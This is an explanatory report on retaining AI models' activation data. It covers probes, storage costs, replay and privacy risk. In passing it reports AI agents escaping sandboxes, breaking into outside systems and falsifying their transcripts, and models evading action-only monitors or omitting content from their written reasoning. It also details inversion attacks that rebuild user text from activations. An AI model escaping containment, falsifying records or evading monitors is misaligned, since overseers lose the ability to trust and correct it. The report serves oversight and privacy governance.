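# Rules for storing AI models' internal activation data: privacy, retention and access

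## What activation data is and why anyone would store it

Activation data is a record of the numbers that an AI model computes internally while it processes text. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, commonly log what users type and what the models answer, but by default they don't keep these internal numbers. The numbers stay in a chip's memory only as long as the computation needs them, and then new ones overwrite them. Software can check them for signs that a user is attempting something harmful or that the model is misbehaving, and an investigator can go back to them months later if someone has stored them. Rules become necessary when a provider (the company that develops or serves the model) or a deployer (an organisation that uses the model in its own product or work) starts to keep some of this data.

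### From tokens to activations

When a user types "How do I get into my late father's laptop?", the model's software first splits the prompt into perhaps eleven tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a list of numbers for each token. At this stage, the list for "late" is the same as it would be in "the train was late".

The lists now pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network transforms the result, and the layer adds the output of both steps to the list that came in. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Reflection AI, uses $h_t^\ell$ for the list of $d$ numbers that enters layer $\ell$ at token $t$. This list is an activation, also called a hidden state or internal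 state. At the token "father", the attention step can draw on "late", so at some layer the activation comes to represent a father who has died rather than one who is behind schedule. The activation at "late" can't draw on "father", because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

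So a model produces one activation per token per layer. For this prompt's 11 tokens, a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per activation (round figures, for illustration) would compute 11 × 60 × 8,000, or about 5.3 million numbers. At two bytes each, storing the activations for these 42 characters of text would take more than ten megabytes.

The attention step also has a working memory. From each token's activation, each layer computes two further lists, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To process the newest token $t$, the layer computes a query $q_t$, compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far, and takes a weighted average of their values:

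$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The keys and values of "my late father" stay the same however long the answer grows, so the serving software saves them instead of computing them again. This is the key-value cache. Engineers built it for speed and had no thought of oversight. But some providers hold the cache between requests, so that a customer who sends the same long document twice does not pay full price twice, and a cache that outlives its request is already a lasting record computed from activations. Call any lasting record of that kind, made while a model serves users, an activation store. A provider can have one without ever having decided to.

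### How software reads them

A list of 8,000 numbers means nothing to a human reader. The simplest instrument for reading it is a probe, a small classifier that outputs a score for one property. A linear probe gives each number in the activation a weight $w$, adds everything up with a constant $b$, and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Researchers at Anthropic describe how to train a probe. They collect texts with yes-or-no labels, run them through the model, take the activations at one layer, pool them into a single list per text, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores match the labels. The probe of Alfano and colleagues is bigger, with about 350,000 trainable parameters, and carries a running state from token to token, so the score at "laptop" also reflects everything before it. In their example of a harmful request, the score starts near zero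 and climbs until it crosses an alert threshold partway through. Our laptop prompt might well raise such a score at "get into". But nothing in the prompt shows whether the person typing is a bereaved child or a thief, so no probe can recover that from the activations.

A probe answers only the question that its makers trained it on. A sparse autoencoder is more general. Engineers train it in advance, without labels, to rewrite an activation $h$ as a list $f$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, from which a decoder can rebuild an approximation $\hat h$ of the original. Training minimises

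$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

in which the first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes long lists. With luck the surviving features correspond to concepts that a person can name. For "father" they might be "parent", "death" and "possession" (an invented example, though a realistic one). *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), from OpenAI's interpretability team, describes combining the two tools: take the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the text, then train a linear probe on those values. A third instrument, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a passage of ordinary prose.

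Scores, features and prose descriptions are derived data. They take up far less space than the activations, and a provider may keep them after discarding the originals. They aren't necessarily less sensitive, because a casual reader can learn more from a stored line reading "parent, death" than from 8,000 raw numbers.

### Activation stores and ordinary logs

An ordinary log of the laptop question would hold the prompt, the answer, the time and the account. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the log may also include that reasoning, called the chain of thought. An agent's log may also include the commands it ran. Some logs hold much less. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that records events such as the start of a deployment or the approval of a model version. To protect privacy, the design allows hashes (short fingerprints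 of data) and redacted summaries in place of content, with pointers to more detailed logs under stricter access control.

Stored activations are useless without tools to interpret them, whereas anyone who can open a text log can read it. These tools generally work for only one model, and often for only one of its layers. But the activations may contain traces of computation that never appeared in the model's text output.

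In principle, though, such a store is redundant, because anyone who has saved the text and the model's weights can compute the activations again, a procedure called replay. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe this way, running recorded conversations, some generated by other models, through a frozen copy of their own model. But replay is impossible if the model is no longer available, and the saved text may differ from what the model processed. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a study of auditing AI agents after the fact, addresses the second problem, since an apparent signal may then be an artefact of the reconstruction. The researchers labelled each activation record to show whether it came from the exact text exported at that point or from a prompt they had rebuilt. Any store that mixes the two would benefit from the same labels.

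### Catching misuse, investigating incidents, auditing behaviour

Probing began as a diagnostic technique. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces it to Alain and Bengio's 2016 work on where information sits in a frozen model, and describes how researchers later turned it into a safety monitor. Probes are attractive for catching misuse because they cost little to run. A second language model that checks every step adds cost and delay, whereas a probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed, so its marginal cost is near zero, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*. Developers also use probes on their own systems. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), they form the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, beneath an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation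 and finally human responders.

None of this requires storing activations. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that captures activations from chosen layers and token positions during live serving and passes them to a probe, which can stop a response before the next token appears. Each activation can be discarded once the probe has scored it. Even training can run on replayed text, as the Reflection AI work shows. Misuse is therefore a good reason to read activations, but a rather weak reason to keep anything beyond the scores and perhaps the flagged cases that somebody needs to check for false alarms.

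Incident investigation is a stronger reason to store activations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes (the isolated environments meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the evidence available to the outside investigators. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board. The agents had looked into how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Replaying a transcript to recover the activations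 requires an accurate transcript and access to the model, and this case had problems with both. By Henry's count, the word "activation" does not appear in METR's 91-page report.

Plain text might have been enough to stop the incident, without stored activations. Henry also quotes OpenAI's statement that its present chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. And Henry concedes that tools for interpreting the internals of such a long and complicated episode are young, so investigators might have learned little from stored activations, though storing them would have preserved the option to try. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies model internals, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for this type of forensic work is growing, and that investigations often depend on what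 a model was "thinking" when it acted.

*Suspicious Minds*, a legal commentary by Winter with Cullen O'Keefe (2026), lists several cases: OpenAI agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a police department.

Auditing means examining a model's behaviour in general, usually before release. A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can detect this recognition in the activations. This is useful because a model's own explanations do not always match its computations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues on similar grounds that outside evaluators who look for deception need access to internals ("white-box" access) as well as to outputs. Activations from invented test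 prompts reveal nothing about customers. Privacy becomes a concern when auditors want to compare test behaviour with real use, because they then need records of real users' conversations.

### Why interest is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its main warning, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in May 2026. It draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and academia, and identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. An accompanying AISI post, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things overseers can examine: activations, chain of thought, external actions, and messages between agents. AISI considers chain of thought the most informative of these currently, but it is under significant pressure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*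 (2026) describes how it can fail: the written reasoning may stop matching the computation behind it, drift into code or become illegible, or the model may manage without it.

In Taylor's summary, white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, are a promising backstop but are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers have begun to use simple probes in production, but more advanced methods remain experimental.

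In the institute's follow-up, published on December 2, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from tests of unreleased models that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

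In another test, AISI's researchers asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without an alert, against under 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It also says little about written reasoning, which this monitor never read. The mathematics result is the one that bears on activations: if a model can do 40 minutes' worth of a student's work with nothing on the page, a transcript is a poorer record of how it got there. Lindsey draws the same lesson from Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2 and calls for white-box monitoring with more urgency. (Lindsey's team builds such tools, so some enthusiasm is to be expected.)

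Developers could follow the May recommendations on logging without storing activations. The recommendations ask for logs "sufficient to reproduce and investigate concerning model behaviours". Complete text plus a preserved copy of the model would satisfy that wording. Today's systems keep their memories as text, but Taylor warns that future ones might keep them as vectors, which are lists of numbers much like activations. Providers would then store internal data as part of running the product normally, and a text log would no longer be enough to reconstruct what happened.

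### The governance problem

Suppose a provider kept the activations for the laptop question. The features that help an investigator see whether the model took the user for a bereaved relative or a burglar also reveal that the user's father has died. The user may have no connection with the incident under investigation. The records can also expose information the provider never meant to collect, since somebody can train a new probe next year to detect something else, such as health or religion, and run it on records already stored. Deleting the prompt does not reliably protect the user, because researchers have reconstructed text from activations in experiments. Investigators have reason to want full records, long retention and the freedom to run new analyses, and each of these increases the privacy risk to the user.

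No known statute, technical standard or code of practice names activation data as of December 2026. One may still exist, so anyone drafting a policy should check the rules for their own sector and country. For now, most rules for an activation store have to come from law on personal data, logs and evidence, from providers' published practices, or from experiments on what the data reveals. These sources carry different weight. A legal duty binds even if lawmakers never imagined this kind of record, although how it applies may be disputed. A provider's published practice shows that something is feasible but does not oblige anyone else to do it. An experiment's findings apply to the models and layers that the researchers tested. Drafters should label any rule without support from one of these sources as a proposal.

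## Choosing what to record

A provider that wants to examine its model's internals later can save anything from the text alone to every number the model computed. The largest record is more than 300,000 times the size of the smallest, so cost rules out some policies even without considering privacy.

### The storage sums

A hypothetical model with realistic proportions might have 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, stored at two bytes each, and process a billion tokens a day. One activation would take about 16 KB. Saving one for each layer would take 1.31 MB per token, which adds up to 1.3 petabytes a day and 39 petabytes a month. Storing the text instead, as four-byte token IDs (each token's number in the model's vocabulary), would take only 120 GB a month.

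Derived data falls in between in size. Storing the 64 strongest sparse features for each token takes 384 bytes if each feature needs four bytes for its identifier and two for its strength. Ten probe scores at two bytes each take 20 bytes.

The key-value cache is larger than one might guess. Assume 8 key-value heads (sets of keys and values that each layer computes in parallel), with 128 numbers in each key and each value. Per token, that gives

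$$2\times 8\times 128\times 80\times 2\ \text{bytes}=327{,}680\ \text{bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the bytes per number. This is 0.33 MB, a quarter of the every-layer record. A provider that holds the cache for an hour on only a tenth of its traffic has about 1.4 terabytes of it at any moment.

| Record | Per token | Per day, at a billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
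| Token IDs | 4 bytes | 4 GB |
| Ten probe scores | 20 bytes | 20 GB |
| 64 sparse features | 384 bytes | 384 GB |
| One layer | 16 KB | 16 TB |
| Key-value cache | 0.33 MB | 328 TB |
| Every layer | 1.31 MB | 1.3 PB |

The table assumes that the provider records everything, but it could record only the exchanges that a safeguard flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard at Anthropic in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that uses more compute. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the example provider had the same rates, and flagged exchanges were of average length, saving every layer for flagged exchanges would take about 650 GB a day, and saving one layer would take about 8 GB. Recording only flagged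 traffic reduces storage 2,000-fold, compared with 80-fold for saving one layer instead of 80.

A provider that records activations only when a probe fires must either hold recent ones in a buffer or recompute them, because by then the chip has overwritten those from earlier in the conversation. The resulting store also contains nothing that the probe missed.

### What each record can answer later

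Saved text shows what the user asked and what the model wrote. With a working copy of the model, investigators can replay the text to answer almost any question about the internals, including questions that nobody has thought of yet. They can also run experiments, such as changing the word "late" and running the prompt again to see whether that word set off the alarm. Even a complete recording of the internals doesn't allow this. Without the model, however, saved text gives no access to the internals.

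A reviewer can use probe scores to establish when an alarm went off, how many more alarms a lower threshold would have raised, and whether the monitor was running at all. The reviewer can't use them to investigate new questions, because they record only what the monitors registered at the time. A score of 0.71 is also meaningless a year later unless the record includes the probe version, the threshold and the part of the conversation it applied to. Alfano and colleagues, for example, set separate thresholds for users' requests and for the model's assistance. Anthropic's system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw output to 0.45 times the second classifier's, so a reviewer who had only the combined figure could not tell which of the two had caused an alarm.

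Keeping only the highest score from each conversation saves a little space but loses the record of where the probe first fired. With only those scores, Alfano and colleagues could not have reported that, in 2,828 test conversations with harmful content, their probe first fired before the first harmful passage in 279 cases, within it in 1,586, after it in 795 and never in 168.

Sparse features can help answer new questions, but only if the relevant concept has a feature. Whether they identify people must be tested separately. The evidence is mixed on how much information they lose. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* reports that probes on sparse features beat probes on raw activations when computing power at the time of use is limited. With more power available, it recommends prompted probing, which adds a question to the text before reading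 the activations. This can be done with replay but not with stored activations, which were recorded without the added question. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, discusses why sparse features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Keeping only the top 64 features also permanently discards the weaker ones, along with whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

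Features are useful for comparing models. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers compared a model before and after a fine-tuning that caused problems, starting with the features whose activity differed most. A provider could make such comparisons from stored features only if the same autoencoder had produced both sets, because feature 4,071 in one autoencoder has no connection with feature 4,071 in another.

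Saving one layer keeps far more options open, because an engineer can later run a new probe on it, a better autoencoder, or a verbaliser that does not exist yet. But somebody has to choose the layer in advance. Alfano and colleagues tried six probe designs at three depths of Beam, Reflection AI's model, and found that layer 26 worked best for three designs and layer 30 for the other three. Cunningham and colleagues' best probe read all layers at once and let through about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed test set. Every version that read fewer layers did worse.

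Recording every layer avoids having to choose between them, but it still omits the intermediate results inside each layer, such as the attention weights, which can't be recomputed without the model's weights. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* (2026), a post from a company that builds interpretability tools, describes how difficult it is to capture activations from Kimi K2, a very large open-weight model. Serving software splits long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document arrive in several batches with different metadata. The model also needs eight chips, and a naive capture yields either fragments or duplicates. Each activation therefore needs a label giving its source token and context, because without labels the provider will have petabytes of data that nobody can match to a conversation.

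A saved key-value cache is a poor substitute for either. In the example model, each layer's keys and values together contain 2,048 numbers, computed from an activation of 8,192, and a probe made for the activation won't run on them.

### When replay can replace storage

During a replay, engineers feed the model the saved tokens instead of sampling new ones. The activations match the originals if the engineers use the exact weights, the full input and the tokens originally sampled, and if the arithmetic is nearly identical.

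"Exact weights" means the copy that served the customer. In their speed tests, Alfano and colleagues ran Beam with its weights compressed to four bits each, and a replay on an uncompressed copy would give somewhat different activations. The full input includes much that the user never sees, such as the developer's instructions, search results, tool outputs and the markers that separate turns. Recording the input as token IDs is safer than recording it as plain text, since an updated tokeniser may split the same sentence differently.

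The remaining conditions concern rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0\qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces models' different answers to the same prompt to the way servers batch requests. A server processes many customers' requests together, and its software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many there are, which changes the rounding. The last digits of one customer's activations therefore depend on how busy the server was. According to the post, the usual explanation, that a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, does not apply in this case, because a model that processes the same batch twice produces the same result,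 bit for bit.

The effects can appear in a model's answers. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set always to pick the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the three operations responsible so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

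So a provider that saves only the prompt and regenerates the answer may get a different answer, and with it different activations. Saving the output tokens removes this problem, because the replay can't wander off into other wording. Small differences remain at each position. (They may be larger in models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, since a rounding error can tip a close choice the other way.)

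Thinking Machines also offers some indirect evidence of how small the differences between original and replayed activations are. In one training method, a sampling program generates text and a separate training program recomputes the probability of each token, which is effectively replay. During a stable run, the divergence between the two programs' probabilities stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. The divergence was exactly zero once the team made the arithmetic in both programs identical. The comparison covers only output probabilities, so it doesn't directly show how far the activations had drifted.

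Exactly reproducible arithmetic slows the server down. A test of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention step. The team had not tried hard to optimise the reproducible version. The fix also does not carry over to different chips or software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips also changes a model's responses, and that in reasoning models a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought. A log meant for replay should therefore also record the hardware and software that served each request.

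Most providers won't pay for bit-exact serving, and for most purposes they probably don't need it, as long as a probe gives the same decision on replay. Alfano and colleagues replayed one recorded session through Beam with two probes, and both gave the same decisions as before on all sixteen of the session's labelled passages. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it comes from a single session chosen to illustrate something else, and a probe's score can change without changing its decision.

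A provider can measure its own replay error with little extra storage. It could save the live probe scores beside the token IDs, at 24 bytes per token in the example, and compare them with the scores on replay. It could also keep the original activation from one layer for one token in every 10,000, which would add 1.6 GB a day. If the original and replayed values agree closely, the provider has little reason to store more for ordinary traffic.

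### Withdrawn models, vector memory and latent reasoning

Replay requires keeping the model, which takes little disk space compared with storing activations. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at two bytes each its weights would take about one terabyte, while the example provider's one-layer record takes 16 terabytes every day. It is harder to keep the old serving software and suitable chips working, and to keep permission to use them. Investigators of OpenAI's July incident could not query the main model involved, and without that access even a perfect transcript cannot be replayed to recover the activations.

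Another reasonable proposal is that providers keep a runnable copy of each model for as long as they keep the logs meant for replay on it. If a provider can't do this, it should replay the conversations already under investigation and save those activations before shutting the model down. Deployers who rent a model through an API don't have the weights, so they need the provider's cooperation for replay.

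Vector memory would break replay in a way that is easier to fix. If an assistant carries notes between sessions as vectors, the provider can save the vectors as they were when the model read them. A memory of 1,000 vectors, each the size of an activation in the example model, would add 16 MB per session. That is much larger than a text log, but about the same size as the activations from every layer for a dozen tokens.

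Reasoning in latent form is harder. The models described so far must pick a token at each step, and replay depends on having that token. A model could instead feed its last activation straight back in as the next input and go through many such steps before producing a word. There would be no sampled tokens to save for those steps. Engineers could still rerun the whole process from the prompt, but the rounding errors from each step would feed into the next with no saved token to correct them. To replay such a model reliably, the provider would have to save each vector that the model fed back, at 16 KB a step in the example, the same as a one-layer record. (This follows from how the computation works. How fast the errors would grow is a matter for experiment.)

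The absence of written working in a transcript is not in itself a reason to store activations. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a model answered hard mathematics questions without writing out any working. If an ordinary model does this inside its layers, the computation still depends only on the tokens and the weights, so rerunning the same model on the same tokens recovers it.

### Live scoring works without a lasting store

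A probe that checks a conversation as it happens needs only the current activation and a short summary of what came before. In Anthropic's system the summary is one number. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw output at token $t$, the software keeps a moving average

$$\bar z_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)\,\bar z_{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old tokens fade.

Attention probes, which give some tokens more weight than others, look as if they would have to revisit the whole conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that they don't. If token $n$ contributes a value $v_n$ with weight $e^{s_n}$, the probe's output is a weighted average, and the server can update the top and bottom of the fraction separately:

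$$A_n=\frac{N_n}{D_n},\qquad N_n=N_{n-1}+e^{s_n}v_n,\qquad D_n=D_{n-1}+e^{s_n}$$

The probe keeps two running totals for each of its parts, however long the conversation. The Reflection AI probe keeps 128 numbers. Even these need a deletion rule, because the scoring software in Reflection AI's speed tests had up to 64 GiB of memory for such totals across all its users.

The Gemini study, published in January 2026, tested how well live probes detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers recorded activations for 3,175 training prompts from a layer halfway through the model. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. Their error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

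The probe the researchers selected had an error of 2.64% on this measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash, simply asked to judge the prompts, had an error of 2.04%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%. Probes appear better than language models in the paper's summary chart, but the full results don't support that for the selected probe. They do show a probe coming close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers sent the 8% of prompts that were hardest for the probe to Flash, the combined error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

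Miss rates varied widely around the averages. A simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3%. But the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

In a November 2026 study, Alfano and colleagues monitored whole sessions of an AI agent at work, including its reasoning and tool use. They split each session into passages and tested whether their probe could locate the harmful ones. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a text monitor built on Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7%. They had set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data.

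Part of that gap arises because the probe flags text more readily. It raised false alarms on 10.8% of harmless passages, against 7.2% for the text monitor. When the task was only to detect whether a session contained anything harmful, the two performed almost equally, at 94.1% and 92.6%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, the text monitor wrongly flagged 0.03% and the probe 0.56%, although the text monitor had the easier task of judging whole sessions after they ended. The probe's clearest advantage is in locating where something went wrong while the session is still running.

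The team also replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam. With the probe in place, the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, so a determined attacker would presumably succeed undetected more often. Running the probe on a chip that was also serving the model cut output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own chip, output fell by only 0.6%.

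### Training and rechecking need saved examples

Training a probe means going over the same examples many times, so the examples have to be stored. Developers disagree, for engineering reasons, about whether to store them as activations. The Gemini researchers advise saving activations to disk because it lets them try new designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues advise recomputing activations during training because moving them out of the chip's fast memory took far longer. The Gemini paper attributes the difference to how many layers the probes read, which was one for Google's and all of them for Anthropic's.

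Long conversations make even one layer of activations hard to store. Some of Google's test prompts ran to about a million tokens, and training on activations from such prompts cost 22 times as much as training on those from short ones. Reflection AI's training set holds 2.1 billion tokens. At Beam's width of 5,120, one layer of activations for that set would take about 22 TB, compared with 8.5 GB for the token IDs. The team kept the recorded tokens and recomputed the activations.

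Labelled text also remains useful after a model is replaced. A probe for Beam is useless on Beam's successor, and so are any activations saved from Beam, but engineers can run the same labelled conversations through the new model and train a new probe. Saved training activations are therefore convenient but not essential. A policy could reasonably require engineers to delete them after each training project while keeping the labelled text for longer, though this is a proposal, not an established practice.

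Whose conversations a provider records matters more. Anthropic generated synthetic exchanges. Google took some of its harmless examples from real user traffic, after removing personal details. More than half of Reflection AI's 52,387 training conversations came from deployment. In the company's test, a probe trained only on its synthetic attack campaign scored 0.698 on conversations from deployment and outside vendors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on a set of about the same size that also included those sources scored 0.836. This is decent evidence against relying on a single synthetic source. It doesn't show that users' conversations are necessary, because the mixed set also included vendors' data. A provider should try purchased or volunteered examples before it turns to its customers' records.

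Rechecking a probe's results also requires the text. In sessions that contained some harm, the Reflection AI probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, an apparently very high false-alarm rate. But when the researchers read the flagged passages, many appeared to contain harmful content that the language model used for labelling had missed. A reviewer with only the scores and labels would have blamed the probe and might well have raised its threshold.

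## Testing what stored activations reveal about people

Someone who holds stored activations and the weights of the model that produced them can often reconstruct users' text, even after the provider has deleted it. This is called inversion. Activations can also reveal information about a user that isn't stated in the text. Most of the evidence on both risks comes from experiments published since July 2025, and it varies considerably by type of record and type of intruder.

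### Why activations identify a text

Several steps inside a model discard information, so one might expect two different prompts to end up with the same activation now and then. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in models of the usual design this practically never happens. If $r(s)$ is the activation at the last token of prompt $s$, then

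$$s\neq s' \implies r(s)\neq r(s')$$

with probability one, provided that the weights started out random and training used ordinary gradient descent.

The proof treats the squared distance between any two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is very smooth (mathematicians call it real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw of weights has no chance of hitting it. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that training can't move the weights onto the thin set. An engineer could still force two prompts' activations to coincide, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting numbers, but it wouldn't happen by accident.

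The proof does not account for rounding on real chips, so the team also checked for matches by comparing 100,000 prompts with one another, about five billion pairs. They found no two with the same last-token activation in any model or layer they tested.

Even if only one prompt matches a stored activation, an intruder still has to find it. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible only if someone can find a working inversion method in practice. The search is feasible because an activation never depends on later tokens, so a searcher can recover the text one token at a time. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that takes at most 1.28 million comparisons. Trying every possible ten-token prompt would take about $10^{51}$.

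### What researchers have recovered

Nikolaou and colleagues gave their search program the weights of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and each token's activation at one layer. The program recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so its success didn't depend on the text being plausible English. It did equally well on 50 ten-token prompts with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to four bits per weight.

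*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) reports a different search method, which an intruder could use with GPT-2's weights and last-layer activations. At its standard setting, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. The figure rose to 97.5% when the search could consider more candidate tokens, though that run also took twice as many steps. The method made most of its errors on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly. This is worse for privacy than the reverse, because a reader loses little when a word like "the" is missing.

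An intruder using this method can also tell which recovered tokens are correct by running them back through the model. The resulting activations either match the stored ones almost exactly or miss by about ten orders of magnitude.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, studied six main open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and used much longer prompts. Using the weights and middle-layer activations of Llama-3-8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical enquiry with an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100, a measure of token overlap that penalises both missing and extra tokens. They recovered none of the longest prompts from Llama-3 without an error, but they recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding collection without an error from Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised for programming.

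Errors in the recovered text often hide very little. In a 384-token message from a mental-health collection, one mistake was "boyfriend" in place of "friend". The recovered text still mentioned the writer's pregnancy, her stepdaughter and a quarrel over who picks up the children.

The same study also tested an intruder without the weights, such as an outside auditor who may submit texts and record the resulting activations. This intruder can train a translation model to turn activations into text. The translation model exactly recovered 61% of short prompts from the same collection as its training texts, but only 13% of somewhat longer prompts from another collection. In a test on activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, a translation model trained on general-purpose requests reached an overlap of 91 for mental-health messages and 60 for coding problems. This kind of intruder recovers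 text more accurately the more they know about what the users write.

Key-value caches are no safer than activations. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 real chatbot conversations and tried to recover the users' input from the caches of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With the model's own weights and some prior measurements of the model, they could recover the input almost perfectly from the cache of any one layer. They then attacked a fine-tuned model using only the weights of its public base model. The similarity of the recovered text to the original, where 1 means identical, was 0.89 from the first layer, 0.26 from the middle layer and 0.76 from the last. When they used the weights of a separately trained model, similarity stayed below 0.1, no better than chance.

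Keeping the weights secret is therefore a real protection against outsiders, but a company that fine-tunes a public model gets much less of it.

All these attacks use an activation or cache entry for every token. Recovering the exact prompt from the last activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Recovering the gist is easier, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs a prompt's meaning from a single list of 2,048 numbers.

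### From test models to deployed ones

None of these experiments used a model with several hundred billion parameters or an agent's session of a hundred thousand tokens, but the results probably carry over to those scales for an intruder who has the weights. The proof doesn't depend on size, and activations don't seem to be closer together in larger models. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the activations of the two closest prompts were 3.98 apart, against 2.28 in the 8-billion version, with both models compressed to four bits. Dong and colleagues also recovered inputs more accurately from their 70-billion model than from the 8-billion one at the same setting (an overlap of 88.3 against 78.5), although it took about seven times as long as on a small model.

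The proof assumes smooth components, so it may not apply to some large models that route tokens to sub-networks, because that routing is a discrete choice. Longer texts also give the search more chances to go wrong, and in Słowikowski and Majewski's method one wrong token spoils the comparison for every token after it.

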